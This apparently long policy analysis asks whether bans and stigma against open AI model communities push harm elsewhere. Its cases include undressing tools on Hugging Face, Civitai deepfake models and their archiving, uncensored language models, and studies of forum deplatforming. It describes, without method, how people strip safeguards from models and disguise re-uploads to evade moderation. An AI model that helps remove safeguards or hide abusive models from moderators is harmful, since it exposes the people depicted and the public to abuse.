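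The group then set up its own image-editing Spaces, without sexual branding, and recorded what people asked for over a week. Every user received an error message and no picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73 percent were sexual. Among those, 83 percent asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in an uploaded photograph, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor. Nearly all the people users wanted to sexualize were women. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved a recognizable public figure, so most of the targets, if real, were private individuals.

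Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound, because they had not advertised the tools for sexual use. There are reasons to doubt this. As Stan notes, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, so a free tool on Hugging Face may attract people who have been refused elsewhere. Someone who got an error message may also have reworded the request and tried again. The group kept no data that would identify users, so it cannot say how many people made the requests. An AI model did the classifying, with human checks on a subset, and it could not establish which photographs showed real people. The experiment is good evidence that heavy demand for abusive images exists in the open, but it reveals little about the average Hugging Face user.

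Most of those users were presumably not hobbyists, since they were only typing requests into someone else's tool. The people who made the models were just as visible. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total, and 96 percent were of women. Civitai also had a public "bounties" board where users offered payment for new models, including some of real people. Makers worked under account names with public download counts, and their audience seems to have encouraged them more than it shamed them. Some Hugging Face users published comparisons of undressing services that scored how well each one preserved the victim's face.

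### Who acts on what is visible

Observation reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. The documented cases begin with journalists or paid researchers, and fellow hobbyists hardly appear in them, though some may have quietly reported models to the host without leaving a public trace. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some models for making sexual images of celebrities, but not others, after reporters sent the company links to them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported on models that Civitai had banned and users had then moved to Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audience" mark on 16.5 percent of the models they identified. They treat the mark as a sign of moderation, but it is a warning and does not stop a download.

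The AI Forensics report produced a quicker response, at least from officials. The group warned Hugging Face before publishing on 28 July 2026. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by 30 July France's high commissioner for childhood, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. On 30 July, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, ranking member of the United States Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask how many such tools the company had found and removed, and how a victim could report one (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

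According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools and said it was working on it, but maintained that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. A universal filter would be difficult because anyone can upload a Space that runs their own code.

AI Forensics, a small nonprofit, responded with a prototype. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, report that 83 percent of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a common toolkit that usually lets another program operate the Space automatically. Their system can submit a test photograph, check whether the result is sexual, and measure whether the face still matches the original. It would miss tools that create a celebrity's likeness without an uploaded photograph, and it depends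 on a somewhat arbitrary threshold for when two faces match. It still found several undressing tools on the site in August, after the publicity and the letters. Both sides may be right about what is technically possible, but the prototype shows that a host that cannot check everything can still check its most popular tools.

Much the same is true of language models stripped of their safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored". These were easy to find because their makers had labelled them, but their visibility had not led to much restraint. A host can leave such models up on principle, since many have legitimate uses, or because it lacks the staff to judge them.

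Openness nonetheless made each of these interventions possible. AI Forensics could inspect the code of public Spaces but left private and restricted ones out of its audit, and a senator can write to a hub's chief executive more easily than to whoever runs a chat group. If abuse moved out of the hubs, outsiders would lose these chances to intervene. How much that would matter depends on how often they use them. Judging by the record so far, they do so occasionally, and hosts respond in part.

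### What the public has gained

A count of dangerous models leaves out the benefits of open tinkering. One creator interviewed by Kang and colleagues found that when he asked a popular image model for a hanbok, the traditional Korean costume, it drew either a Japanese kimono or something unrelated. He collected and labelled pictures of hanbok and trained a model to draw it. Another creator visited a salon to buy photographs for a model of Afro hairstyles, and the physiotherapist made educational materials. Once models like these are public, other people can use and improve them.

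Volunteers compress models so that a wider public can run them on cheaper machines, and they often work on both harmless and safeguard-stripped models. One of the three accounts that dominate copying in the 10a Labs data had published more than 26,000 models, only a small share of them safeguard-stripped. A host that closed the account to remove those would also delete thousands of ordinary files.

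Researchers have benefited too, since they could conduct the three surveys of safeguard-stripped models only because makers published their work, often with notes on how they did it. Developers can use the results to learn which safeguards are easy to remove. Sokhansanj noticed that hobbyists were making fewer stripped versions of Microsoft's Phi models even as Microsoft released new ones, and suspects that Phi's specialized training makes its safeguards harder to remove. If that is right, it is useful to anyone designing an open model, and nobody would have noticed the decline if hobbyists had kept their models private. But the same openness gave anyone on GitHub a tool that removes safeguards with one command.

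Nobody has measured these benefits well enough to compare them with the harm, but most of them come from work that doesn't involve undressing strangers in photos or writing malware. A host could remove every undressing tool it found and keep the hanbok model, if it could tell the two apart and the model's maker still felt welcome.

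## What happened when open-model communities were restricted or condemned?

When hosts removed AI models, some users saved copies and posted them elsewhere. Condemnation alone has had less visible effect. Yannic Kilcher in 2022 and Eric Hartford in 2023 drew personal criticism for models they had fine-tuned, but both kept publishing openly. None of these cases has a good comparison group, so they are better evidence of where files went than of how much harm the pressure prevented.

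### AI Dungeon's filter in 2021

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. In early 2021 it depended on OpenAI's closed models, but a dispute over content filtering gave some players a reason to join an open-model community. Latitude, the game's developer, writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that some players had published stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. By its account, OpenAI prohibited such content and gave Latitude little time to either write its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games.

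Utah Business reports that Latitude switched on a test filter on April 26 without telling players. According to a Wired article in the AI Incident Database, some players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. Latitude's system banned some accounts by mistake, and its staff read private stories to comply with OpenAI's policy. The model also produced forbidden material unprompted, because its training data contained some, and Latitude banned players for text they had not written. Hardly anyone would defend what the rule prohibited, but its enforcement made ordinary players feel like suspects.

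Some players moved to services built on open models. NovelAI, a paid storytelling service, opened in beta on June 15, seven weeks after the filter appeared. *AI Dungeon Alternatives*, a page in the software directory AlternativeTo, describes NovelAI as running on GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. Others took up KoboldAI, an open-source program for the same purpose. The claim that most players left comes from a forum comment without figures, so the size of the move is unknown. NovelAI is a commercial cloud service with a known operator, so the players who joined it had switched to a more permissive company rather than gone into hiding.

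The clearest loss of oversight happened inside AI Dungeon. Latitude stoped reading players' stories in August 2021. That same month, Techdirt recounts, it agreed with OpenAI to send requests caught by OpenAI's filter to its own models instead of blocking them. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier and began encrypting stories, and it promises in AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* that it never moderates unpublished single-player content. Latitude still prohibits sexual content involving children, but its first attempt at oversight was so intrusive that it has since given up most of its means of noticing such content in private play, even among players who never left.

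### GPT-4chan in 2022

Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and misogynist abuse. He named the model GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted more than 30,000 messages on the board over a few days, without telling the people there. On June 3, 2022, he released a video about the experiment and the model itself on Hugging Face. According to the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022), AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner alerted Hugging Face to the model and criticized the experiment as one that no research ethics board would pass. The magazine also reports that Hugging Face limited access to the model, using a feature its engineers had hurried to finish, and soon afterwards disabled downloads.

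Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the posting experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" and that the company would probably have discouraged it if asked, according to Fortune (2022). Kilcher had consulted Hugging Face about releasing the model, though apparently not about the bots. An employee said afterwards that the company should probably have asked him to wait until it could restrict access. People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times by the time the company restricted it. Several of them put copies elsewhere and posted links on Twitter, Reddit and other sites.

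The main public condemnation came on June 21, when two academics, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed. The statement, as printed in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, called Kilcher's deployment of the model "a clear example of irresponsible practice". Hugging Face had already removed the model, so the statement cannot have caused the removal or the first wave of copying. It condemned Kilcher's actions, but some readers took it as an attack on him because it named one person. Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted release but thought that a letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

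Kilcher did not retreat to a private group. His account is still listed on Hugging Face and includes another model, "totally-harmless-model", last updated in August 2022. The account also belongs to OpenAssistant, a project that built an open chatbot. His case is a poor test of how stigma affects ordinary hobbyists, though, because he already had a large audience, and messages on his Discord server show that he and his collaborators partly expected the anger. The video became the fifth most watched on his channel. Condemnation can be a reward for somebody who gets attention by provoking people, whereas an unknown hobbyist with a cautious employer might well have stopped. The criticism also brought Oakden-Rayner transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

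### The "uncensored" WizardLM in 2023

Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, trained a version of the language model WizardLM on examples with the refusals removed. The model was built on Meta's LLaMA, which had restrictions on redistribution. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user objected that Hartford had published the complete weights instead of "deltas", a file of differences that is useful only to someone who already has the original. Hartford thanked the user and promised to convert the file that day.

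Other commenters thought the licence was a pretext. One pointed out that the site had dozens or even hundreds of models derived from LLaMA, and that the user who complained had reported only the uncensored one. The same commenter accused the user of emailing threats to Hartford, but nothing else in the discussion supports this. After several personal insults, most aimed at the user who had complained, a Hugging Face employee closed the discussion and promised to look into the original report.

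The practical effect was small. On May 11, 2023, Ezi (2023) proposed in *update license* that the model's licence label change from a permissive open-source licence to "other", and the model stayed up with the new label. Hartford complained of the "shrill demagoguery" of human opponents in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, but he stayed and continued his work. Disapproval from one group did him little harm while another group was supporting him. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* reports that the venture capital firm paid for the computing behind his next project, Dolphin, and planned a dinner where grant recipients could make professional contacts. In 2026 a larger version of his WizardLM still had a public page, QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*.

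Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 in 2024 and withdrew it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people who had already downloaded it re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Nobody had shamed the model's users or called them dangerous. People copy a sought-after model when it disappears, whatever the reason, so the copying of GPT-4chan is weak evidence that stigma drove work out of sight.

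### Civitai's new rules in 2025

Civitai removed far more than was removed in any of the earlier disputes. On April 23, 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, as well as images of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Models of real people could stay on the site, but Civitai made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them there. Civitai announced that "some things have to change in order to continue operating", as quoted in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

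In May Civitai banned all models of real people, citing the payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also mentions the outlet's own reporting as a source of pressure. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* had found that about 15 percent of the items it surveyed (33,804 of 221,304) were models of real people. At least 50,000 were eventually deleted.

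Civitai gave makers short notice of the ban, and other users used that time to archive models. Some had begun organizing an archive on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai signalled that more changes were coming, and the ban sped up their work. 404 Media describes a channel with hundreds of members who looked for deleted models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using software that transferred files in batches. The reporter found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

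Five thousand is about a tenth of the models that Civitai is known to have deleted. The share that survives must be larger, because the reporter could find only what the archivists had catalogued, the archivists were still adding files, and many more copies must be on private disks. Even so, most of the deleted models had not reappeared where an investigator with a complete list could find them.

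The archivists gave the files dull names such as "Test model", so nobody could find one by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. A user had to go to a separate website and enter the model's old name, its old address or the digital fingerprint Civitai had used to identify it. The reporter could do this because the *Perpetuating Misogyny* researchers supplied a spreadsheet of the deleted models. These precautions kept out casual visitors, who previously could have come across such models while browsing. They also hid the files from Hugging Face's moderators and from anyone who might have complained. In the terms of the break-even calculation, both reach and detection fell, but nobody has measured either drop.

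Hugging Face, where the files were re-uploaded, prohibits sexual content used for harassment or made without explicit consent, but its policy did not specifically forbid models that reproduce a person's face. Most of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want those for satire. Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions.

A host can't easily tell what a model is for by inspecting the file. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that the host often can't see the training data, and that a model can combine scattered facts or images into something that none of them contained. Problems may appear only after many people have started using the model. Hosts therefore rely heavily on names, descriptions and user complaints. The archivists had removed the names and descriptions.

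Payment firms' pressure on Civitai also left makers able to take paid orders elsewhere. *Monet*, the 2026 study of harmful image models, found 5,405 listings with links to outside services. Sites that charge for access, such as Patreon and Ko-fi, accounted for 43 percent of the distinct links. One operation connected 668 listings through a shared order form and a public list of 914 completed commissions.

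### What moved to the archive

*Monet* is the broadest attempt so far to track such models across sites. The researchers took 99 search terms from the rules of seven hubs, searched those hubs and an eighth site, CivArchive, and used GPT-5 to sort the results. They identified 23,947 listings of models tailored to harmful services, dating from October 2022 to May 2026. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that about 88 percent of the harmful labels were correct.

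The researchers defined "harmful" broadly, as anything that at least one of the seven hubs prohibited or restricted. About 38 percent of the listings were included for copying protected characters or similar material, and 17,499 for sexualized poses or camera angles, which Civitai's policy did not restrict. Only 935 were included for using the likeness of a real person. The researchers also counted each version and copy separately, and about 41 percent of the listings are mirrors of models on other sites, so there are far fewer than 23,947 distinct models.

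CivArchive lists models from other hubs and publishes no content policy. According to *Monet*, more listings of harmful models date from April 2025 than from any other month, and CivArchive holds 62 percent of that month's total. Of these, 79 percent are dated April 24, the day after Civitai announced its first new rules. *Monet* describes this as a "mass migration" and suggests that the rules may have influenced where developers put their models.

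Their own data suggest a bulk import rather than a migration of makers. All 8,318 of CivArchive's listings are mirrors. The site mostly provides descriptions and links, while the files remain on other hubs or in storage on Hugging Face. One person with a script could have imported thousands of entries in an afternoon, which is more likely than thousands of makers deciding to move their work to a catalogue on the same Thursday.

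The makers' own links suggest the same thing. Many advertise a second place to find their work, and 318 of the Civitai listings linked to TensorArt, a commercial hub with a content policy, while only one linked to CivArchive. The stored files on Hugging Face came from just 424 accounts, and two of the collections there hold an identical set of 9,982 files, close to the limit for a single folder. This pattern is typical of collectors, whom some makers resist. Four makers had added long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their model descriptions to trace unauthorized copies and perhaps get strict hosts to delete them.

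The difference matters because the displacement argument is about how makers behave after a ban. A maker whose work ends up in an archive, perhaps against their wishes, has not joined a rougher community or become less careful as a result. Archives make removal less effective, which reduces the benefits of a ban, but that isn't evidence that makers became more dangerous.

Few of CivArchive's listings replaced models banned elsewhere. The researchers found that 997 of them, or 11.99 percent, had already disappeared from their original platform, Civitai in every case. That is about one in six of the listings for which CivArchive names Civitai as a source, and about 4 percent of everything in the study. The paper calls these models "banned" but doesn't explain how it distinguished bans from deletions by the models' makers. The other 88 percent were still on their original platform, so most of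 the archive duplicated listings available elsewhere. CivArchive was also open to the public, which allowed the researchers to study it.

### Did reach or demand fall?

In *Monet*, CivArchive's listings average 23,023 downloads each, against 1,549 on Civitai, and account for around nine-tenths of all downloads in the study. The most popular listing has more than 19 million. These higher figures may not mean that the archive made harmful models more popular.

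These download counts probably don't measure downloads from CivArchive. The entry with 19 million downloads is a copy of a listing on another hub, SeaArt, and CivArchive appears to have copied the figure along with the description. The figure is unusually high even for SeaArt, where the listings that the researchers collected directly average 172 downloads. If the counts came with the imported listings, they mostly reflect popularity before the copying, and the study's total may include the same downloads twice. The counts cannot show whether a model gained or lost users after its removal.

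Makers added 451 harmful models to Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May, a fall of about 1 percent. *Monet* presents this as evidence that the rules had little impact on uploads. The figures are good evidence that makers of adult images and copied characters, the two largest groups in the data, did not abandon Civitai in the first weeks. They are much weaker evidence about the content Civitai had banned, because the monthly totals combine every category and most categories were still allowed.

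The comparison may also understate the fall. The researchers updated their data in May 2026, and if they counted only models still on Civitai at that point, the April 2025 figure would omit those uploaded early that month and deleted under the new rules. Two adjacent months are also a short record, especially since the stricter ban arrived in the second.

The evidence that reach fell is mostly indirect. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted nearly 35,000 public deepfake models before the ban, and *Monet* found 935 listings of real people a year after it. Most of that drop must come from differences in method. *Monet* used about ten search terms for each kind of harm, and a term like "nudify" would not match a model named after an actress. Its classifier also missed some names in which makers had replaced letters with digits.

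The change in how people could find such models is better evidence. In early 2025 anyone could type a celebrity's name into Civitai and see ranked results with sample pictures. By the summer they had to know about the archive and the deleted model's name, and might still find nothing. Such obstacles usually discourage people who are merely curious. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the trade significantly, "at least temporarily", which is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't measure the ban's actual effect.

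The models may have regained their reach in other ways. Two commercial services offered 3,930 of the models in *Monet* on their own computers, so customers could use them without downloading anything. Of those models, 1,517 matched listings on CivArchive. The services do not publish usage figures, though they could in principle record and refuse requests.

Nothing suggests that demand for sexual images of real people went away. When AI Forensics set up test tools on Hugging Face in 2026, most visitors wanted to sexualize a photograph. Such editing tools need only one picture of the victim, not a specially trained LoRA. Some former users of Civitai's celebrity models may have switched to them, which would be displacement to an easier method. But the tools were improving anyway, and people could use them to target classmates and colleagues no hobbyist had made a model of. Demand for them would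 probably have grown even without the ban.

### Hugging Face and private archives in late 2026

Public warnings about language models have coincided with rising interest in them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that models that never refuse had become more accessible and popular in recent months. In it, Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, said that anyone could now run a state-of-the-art model "for great things and terrible things". Better base models and easier tools are enough to explain the growth, and there is no sign that disapproval contributed to it.

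In October, Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 version advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 model without safeguards from the same account. It had a less aggressive name, and people could download it after accepting some conditions. The maker claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other accounts still advertised models for offensive security, and the makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Compressed copies like those 10a Labs counted make such removals even harder.

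After the removal, a user looking for help with an attack could therefore still find several similar models without going to a private archive. If model makers learned anything from the removal, it was probably to choose milder names. Hugging Face could still test such models, but its policy depends on what a model was designed for, which a test of its abilities can't determine.

Private and ungoverned ways of sharing models existed before any of this pressure. In November 2023, about seventeen months before Civitai's new rules, Gorwa and Veale listed a peer-to-peer system, where users pass files directly to one another, with no content policy and no known jurisdiction. People also have ordinary reasons to keep private collections. A favourite model may vanish because its maker loses interest or its host closes, and large files are slow to download again. An archive's existence is therefore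 poor evidence that restrictions created it, especially if its contents are still available on a public hub. Better evidence would be a rise in membership soon after a ban, or makers who publish in the archive first and no longer publish anywhere else.

### Displacement and persistence

The cases differ in what moved and who stayed. In the table, "persistence" means makers or users continued in the same place despite the pressure.

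| Case | Pressure | Evidence of displacement | Evidence of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Filter, bans and staff reading stories | Some players moved to services using open models; number unknown | The game continued, with less oversight of private play |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Removal, then a public statement | Copies appeared on other sites | The maker kept a public account |
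| WizardLM, 2023 | Complaints about licence and purpose | None recorded | The model stayed up and its maker gained funding |
| Civitai, 2025 | Payment pressure and two sets of rules | Over 5,000 deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face | Uploads of other restricted kinds barely changed |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Removal of one model | None recorded | The maker's similar models stayed up |

AI Dungeon is the only case in which people clearly moved, and they were responding to a filter that punished users who had done nothing wrong. In the GPT-4chan and Civitai cases, files moved elsewhere. In the two episodes where critics shamed a particular maker, the maker carried on, but both men were unusually confident and had their own audiences. These records would not include hobbyists who quietly gave up after reading the criticism or who carried on in a private chat.

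All five lack a comparison group, meaning similar people or models that did not face the pressure. The withdrawal of WizardLM 2 is a rough substitute because people copied the model without any stigma, but it can't show how much stigma adds to the copying. For Civitai, a researcher could make a better comparison between models of real people and models of cartoon characters, which the site still allowed. This would mean tracking new uploads and downloads of both across several hubs before and after May 2025.

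Without such a comparison, the effects of a new model or tool can easily be mistaken for the effects of a rule. *Deepfakes on Demand* found a drastic rise in deepfake models in August 2024, when a developer released Flux, an image model that was better than its open predecessors and cheap to fine-tune. Civitai had not changed its policy that month. If it had announced a ban in the same week, the ban would have seemed to backfire.

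## What happens to other online communities after a ban or shutdown?

Bans usually make an online community smaller, but the members who regroup elsewhere are often more hostile than before. Whether total harm falls depends largely on how many regroup. Researchers have measured the effects of bans far better for discussion forums than for AI models, because forum posts have dates and usernames that they can compare before and after a ban. Most of the forums they studied existed to ridicule people or spread extremist ideas, so ordinary members took part in the harm, unlike ordinary home fine-tuners.

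### How many people leave

In June 2015 Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, banned r/fatpeoplehate, where members posted pictures of overweight people to mock them. In August it banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared 22,211 contributors to the first forum and 3,347 to the second with equal numbers of other Reddit users, matched on account age, how much they posted and how other users had rated their comments. After the ban, 21.2 percent of the r/fatpeoplehate group stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10.5 percent of their matches. For r/CoonTown the figures were 19.3 and 15.7 percent. Some of those who left would probably have gone anyway, so the bans drove about 11 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second off the site.

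Members who stayed on Reddit used at least 80 percent less hate speech, judging by a hand-checked list of words typical of the two forums. On a longer, unchecked list, the fall for r/CoonTown was 59 percent. Some members set up replacement forums, but Reddit banned these or they died out within weeks. Others became more active in existing subreddits, where hate speech did not rise significantly as a result.

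The study covered only Reddit. The BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech* reports that the researchers said Reddit had made the trolls "someone else's problem", because many who left had gone to a network that did not moderate them.

That network was mainly Voat, an unmoderated copy of Reddit. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) estimated how many people moved there from r/fatpeoplehate and from r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit banned in September 2018. They counted the new accounts in the matching Voat forums over the six months after each ban, subtracted the number they would have expected without the ban, and assumed that the rest belonged to people from the banned forum. By this estimate, 19 percent of r/fatpeoplehate's contributors and 73 percent of r/GreatAwakening's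 joined Voat. Only 4 percent of r/fatpeoplehate's contributors left Reddit altogether for Voat, compared with 32 percent of r/GreatAwakening's.

Monti and colleagues suggest that mocking fat people was a casual pastime for many members, while QAnon was part of its believers' identity. They also mention a simpler explanation, that Voat was tiny in 2015 but had several QAnon forums by 2018. The 73 percent figure may be too high. r/GreatAwakening had over 71,000 subscribers, and the study counted only the 24,569 who had posted in the previous six months. Some of the new Voat accounts could belong to people who had only read the forum on Reddit, or who had never used it.

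Hobbyists probably include both people who would move to another site after a ban and people who would not. 10a Labs found that 61 percent of the accounts that made safeguard-stripped models had published only one, so many of the account owners may not care enough to move. Makers who regard safeguards as censorship have more reason to move.

### How the movers change

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities whose leaders had organized moves to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their loneliness, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The study compared the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after it, leaving out the most turbulent weeks.

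After the move from Reddit, daily posts fell by 55 percent for r/The_Donald and 73 percent for r/Incels. The number of active users fell even more sharply, and fewer new people joined. Posts per person rose because casual members had dropped out, not because the ban had made committed members post more. The researchers looked for people with the same username on both sites and found 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, but after the move those from r/The_Donald typically posted about 43 percent less and those from r/Incels about 31 percent less.

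The toxic share of posts by the matched r/The_Donald users, however, rose by about 32 percent, as measured by software that scores the rudeness of posts. The share for r/Incels users rose by 10 percent, which was not statistically significant. The 32 percent figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers included only people with at least one toxic post in each period, and someone who posts less needs a higher toxic share to qualify. But in everyone's posts about the group's usual targets, the toxic share also jumped, by 42 percent, before slowly declining.

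If the 32 percent rise applied to every post, the new site would have contained about 59 percent as many toxic posts as the old forum (0.45 × 1.32). Horta Ribeiro and colleagues do not say whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because nobody knows how closely toxic posts track real-world harm.

A move can also reduce the audience. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measured attention beyond the sites that had banned the influencers and found that it fell. However, *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that people banned from Twitter differed from similar users who still had Twitter accounts mainly in being more active on Gettr, a less moderated rival, and staying there longer. People who lose their account on the main site depend entirely on the alternative. A model hub therefore has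 reason to remove a harmful file without expelling its maker, at least on a first offence, because a maker who keeps an account has an incentive to follow the hub's rules.

### Putting the figures into the break-even condition

Pressure lowers total harm when k, the factor by which harm per mover changes, is below 1 + d/m, where d is the share of people who quit and m the share who move. Monti and colleagues estimate m but not d, because a person who never joined Voat may have given up the activity, continued it on Reddit or gone to a third site. The table therefore uses two assumptions. The generous one is that everyone who did not join Voat quit. The strict one is that only people who left Reddit without joining Voat quit, and that those who stayed on Reddit carried on as before.

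| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors before the ban | 70,739 | 24,569 |
| Estimated to have joined Voat | 13,342 (m = 0.19) | 17,855 (m = 0.73) |
| Break-even k, generous assumption | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Break-even k, strict assumption | 1.8 | about 1.15 |
| Toxic share of movers' messages, before and after | 29%, 36% | 21%, 30% |
| Assumed k | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Total harm at the assumed k (1 = before the ban) | 0.23 to 0.89 | 1.04 to 1.2 |

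The values of k are assumed to equal the rise in the toxic share of messages, as if the people who moved posted as much as before to an audience of the same size. With these values, the ban of r/fatpeoplehate reduced harm under both the generous assumption and the less generous one. The generous one is closer to the truth, since Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that the members who stayed on Reddit largely stopped using hate speech.

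Whether the ban of r/GreatAwakening backfired depends on the audience, which the study did not measure. The ban appears to have backfired slightly, but most movers posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, and Voat was a much smaller site. If these two changes together cut the harm per mover by a third, k would be 0.95, and the ban would have reduced harm even if nobody had quit. The result for r/fatpeoplehate holds over a wide range of k because so few people moved.

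### When another site is ready

Parler was a lightly moderated social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, and it stayed offline until February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites. The data came from people whom the research firm Nielsen pays to let it track their browsing. It included visits to eleven fringe sites and apps, even by people who didn't post.

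After Parler went offline, the chance that one of its users visited another fringe site on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. These increases roughly cancelled the fall in visits to Parler, so total use of fringe sites did not change significantly. This is the clearest case of nearly complete displacement, although the sample was small, the period was politically extraordinary and the data measured visits rather than harm.

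Parler's users had little to lose by moving because they were already on a fringe site, and Gab and Rumble offered much the same thing. Members of a subreddit who moved to a new website gave up Reddit's search, front page and millions of passing readers. By analogy, closing one small archive of AI models would probably just send its users to another archive, while a maker removed from a large hub would lose more.

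Parler also tightened its own rules, which allows a rough comparison with closure. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users wrote less toxic posts and shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, but linked to questionable sources more often. The most hostile users may have moved to other platforms, where the study did not track them.

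### Removing leaders and attacking a whole site

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six occasions on which Facebook removed only a hate organization's leaders, taking down several hundred core members at once. It tracked 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the removed members' posts. Before the removals, these followers saw an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day. Afterward they saw nearly half a piece less, and the drop was not due only to the loss of the leaders' own posts. The most engaged followers reacted by viewing and posting more hateful content, but within two months they too were below their earlier level.

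Thomas and Wahedi work for Facebook's owner, Meta, and relied on its software to decide what was hateful. They could not see what followers did on other sites. They argue that if the closest followers had easily found the organization elsewhere, they would have immediately become less active on Facebook. This argument is plausible but indirect. A hub could use a similar approach with models, since three accounts made 52 percent of the safeguard-stripped copies that 10a Labs counted. The benefit would be smaller, though, because a model still works as well after its maker has gone, while a hate group's followers need leaders to keep producing material.

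The campaign against Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organized harassment, was much broader. In August 2022, a Canadian transgender activist whom its members had targeted began a Twitter campaign to make technology firms drop the site. Cloudflare, which protected it from floods of malicious traffic, dropped it on September 3, and several other companies followed. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) collected all of the forum's 10.1 million public posts for *No Easy Way Out* and found that the firms kept it completely offline for only about two weeks in total. Members talked on Telegram, a messaging service, while the forum was down and came back when it returned, with no significant shift to its main rival. By the end of 2022, posts and active users had fallen by about half.

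Vu and colleagues also report that 87 percent of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members, who had written most of the posts. These percentages are misleading because they include every account that had posted since 2013, and many of those must have gone quiet years before the campaign. The halving of daily activity is a better measure of the campaign's effect. The pressure probably still drove out mainly the least committed people, since core members who came back posted almost as often as before.

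The campaign also drew people to the forum. Web searches for it rose sevenfold for a few days, and 1,488 newcomers posted after Cloudflare's decision. For about two weeks their posts were 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as before, then gradually fell to the level of existing members' posts. The campaigners lost interest, and the forum's owner set up a hosting company to keep it online. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether its victims were safer.

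Researchers still disagree about whether such bans work, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, published in October 2025. Some of the disagreement comes from what they measure. Studies of a single site mostly find that it became less hateful, while studies that follow people to other sites find smaller gains or, for Parler, none.

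### Backpage and the loss of evidence

The closure of Backpage is the best test of whether pressure hides an activity from the authorities. Backpage was the largest American website for commercial sex ads, some of them posted by traffickers, who force adults or children into selling sex. Federal authorities seized the site on April 6, 2018. Five days later, a law known as FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

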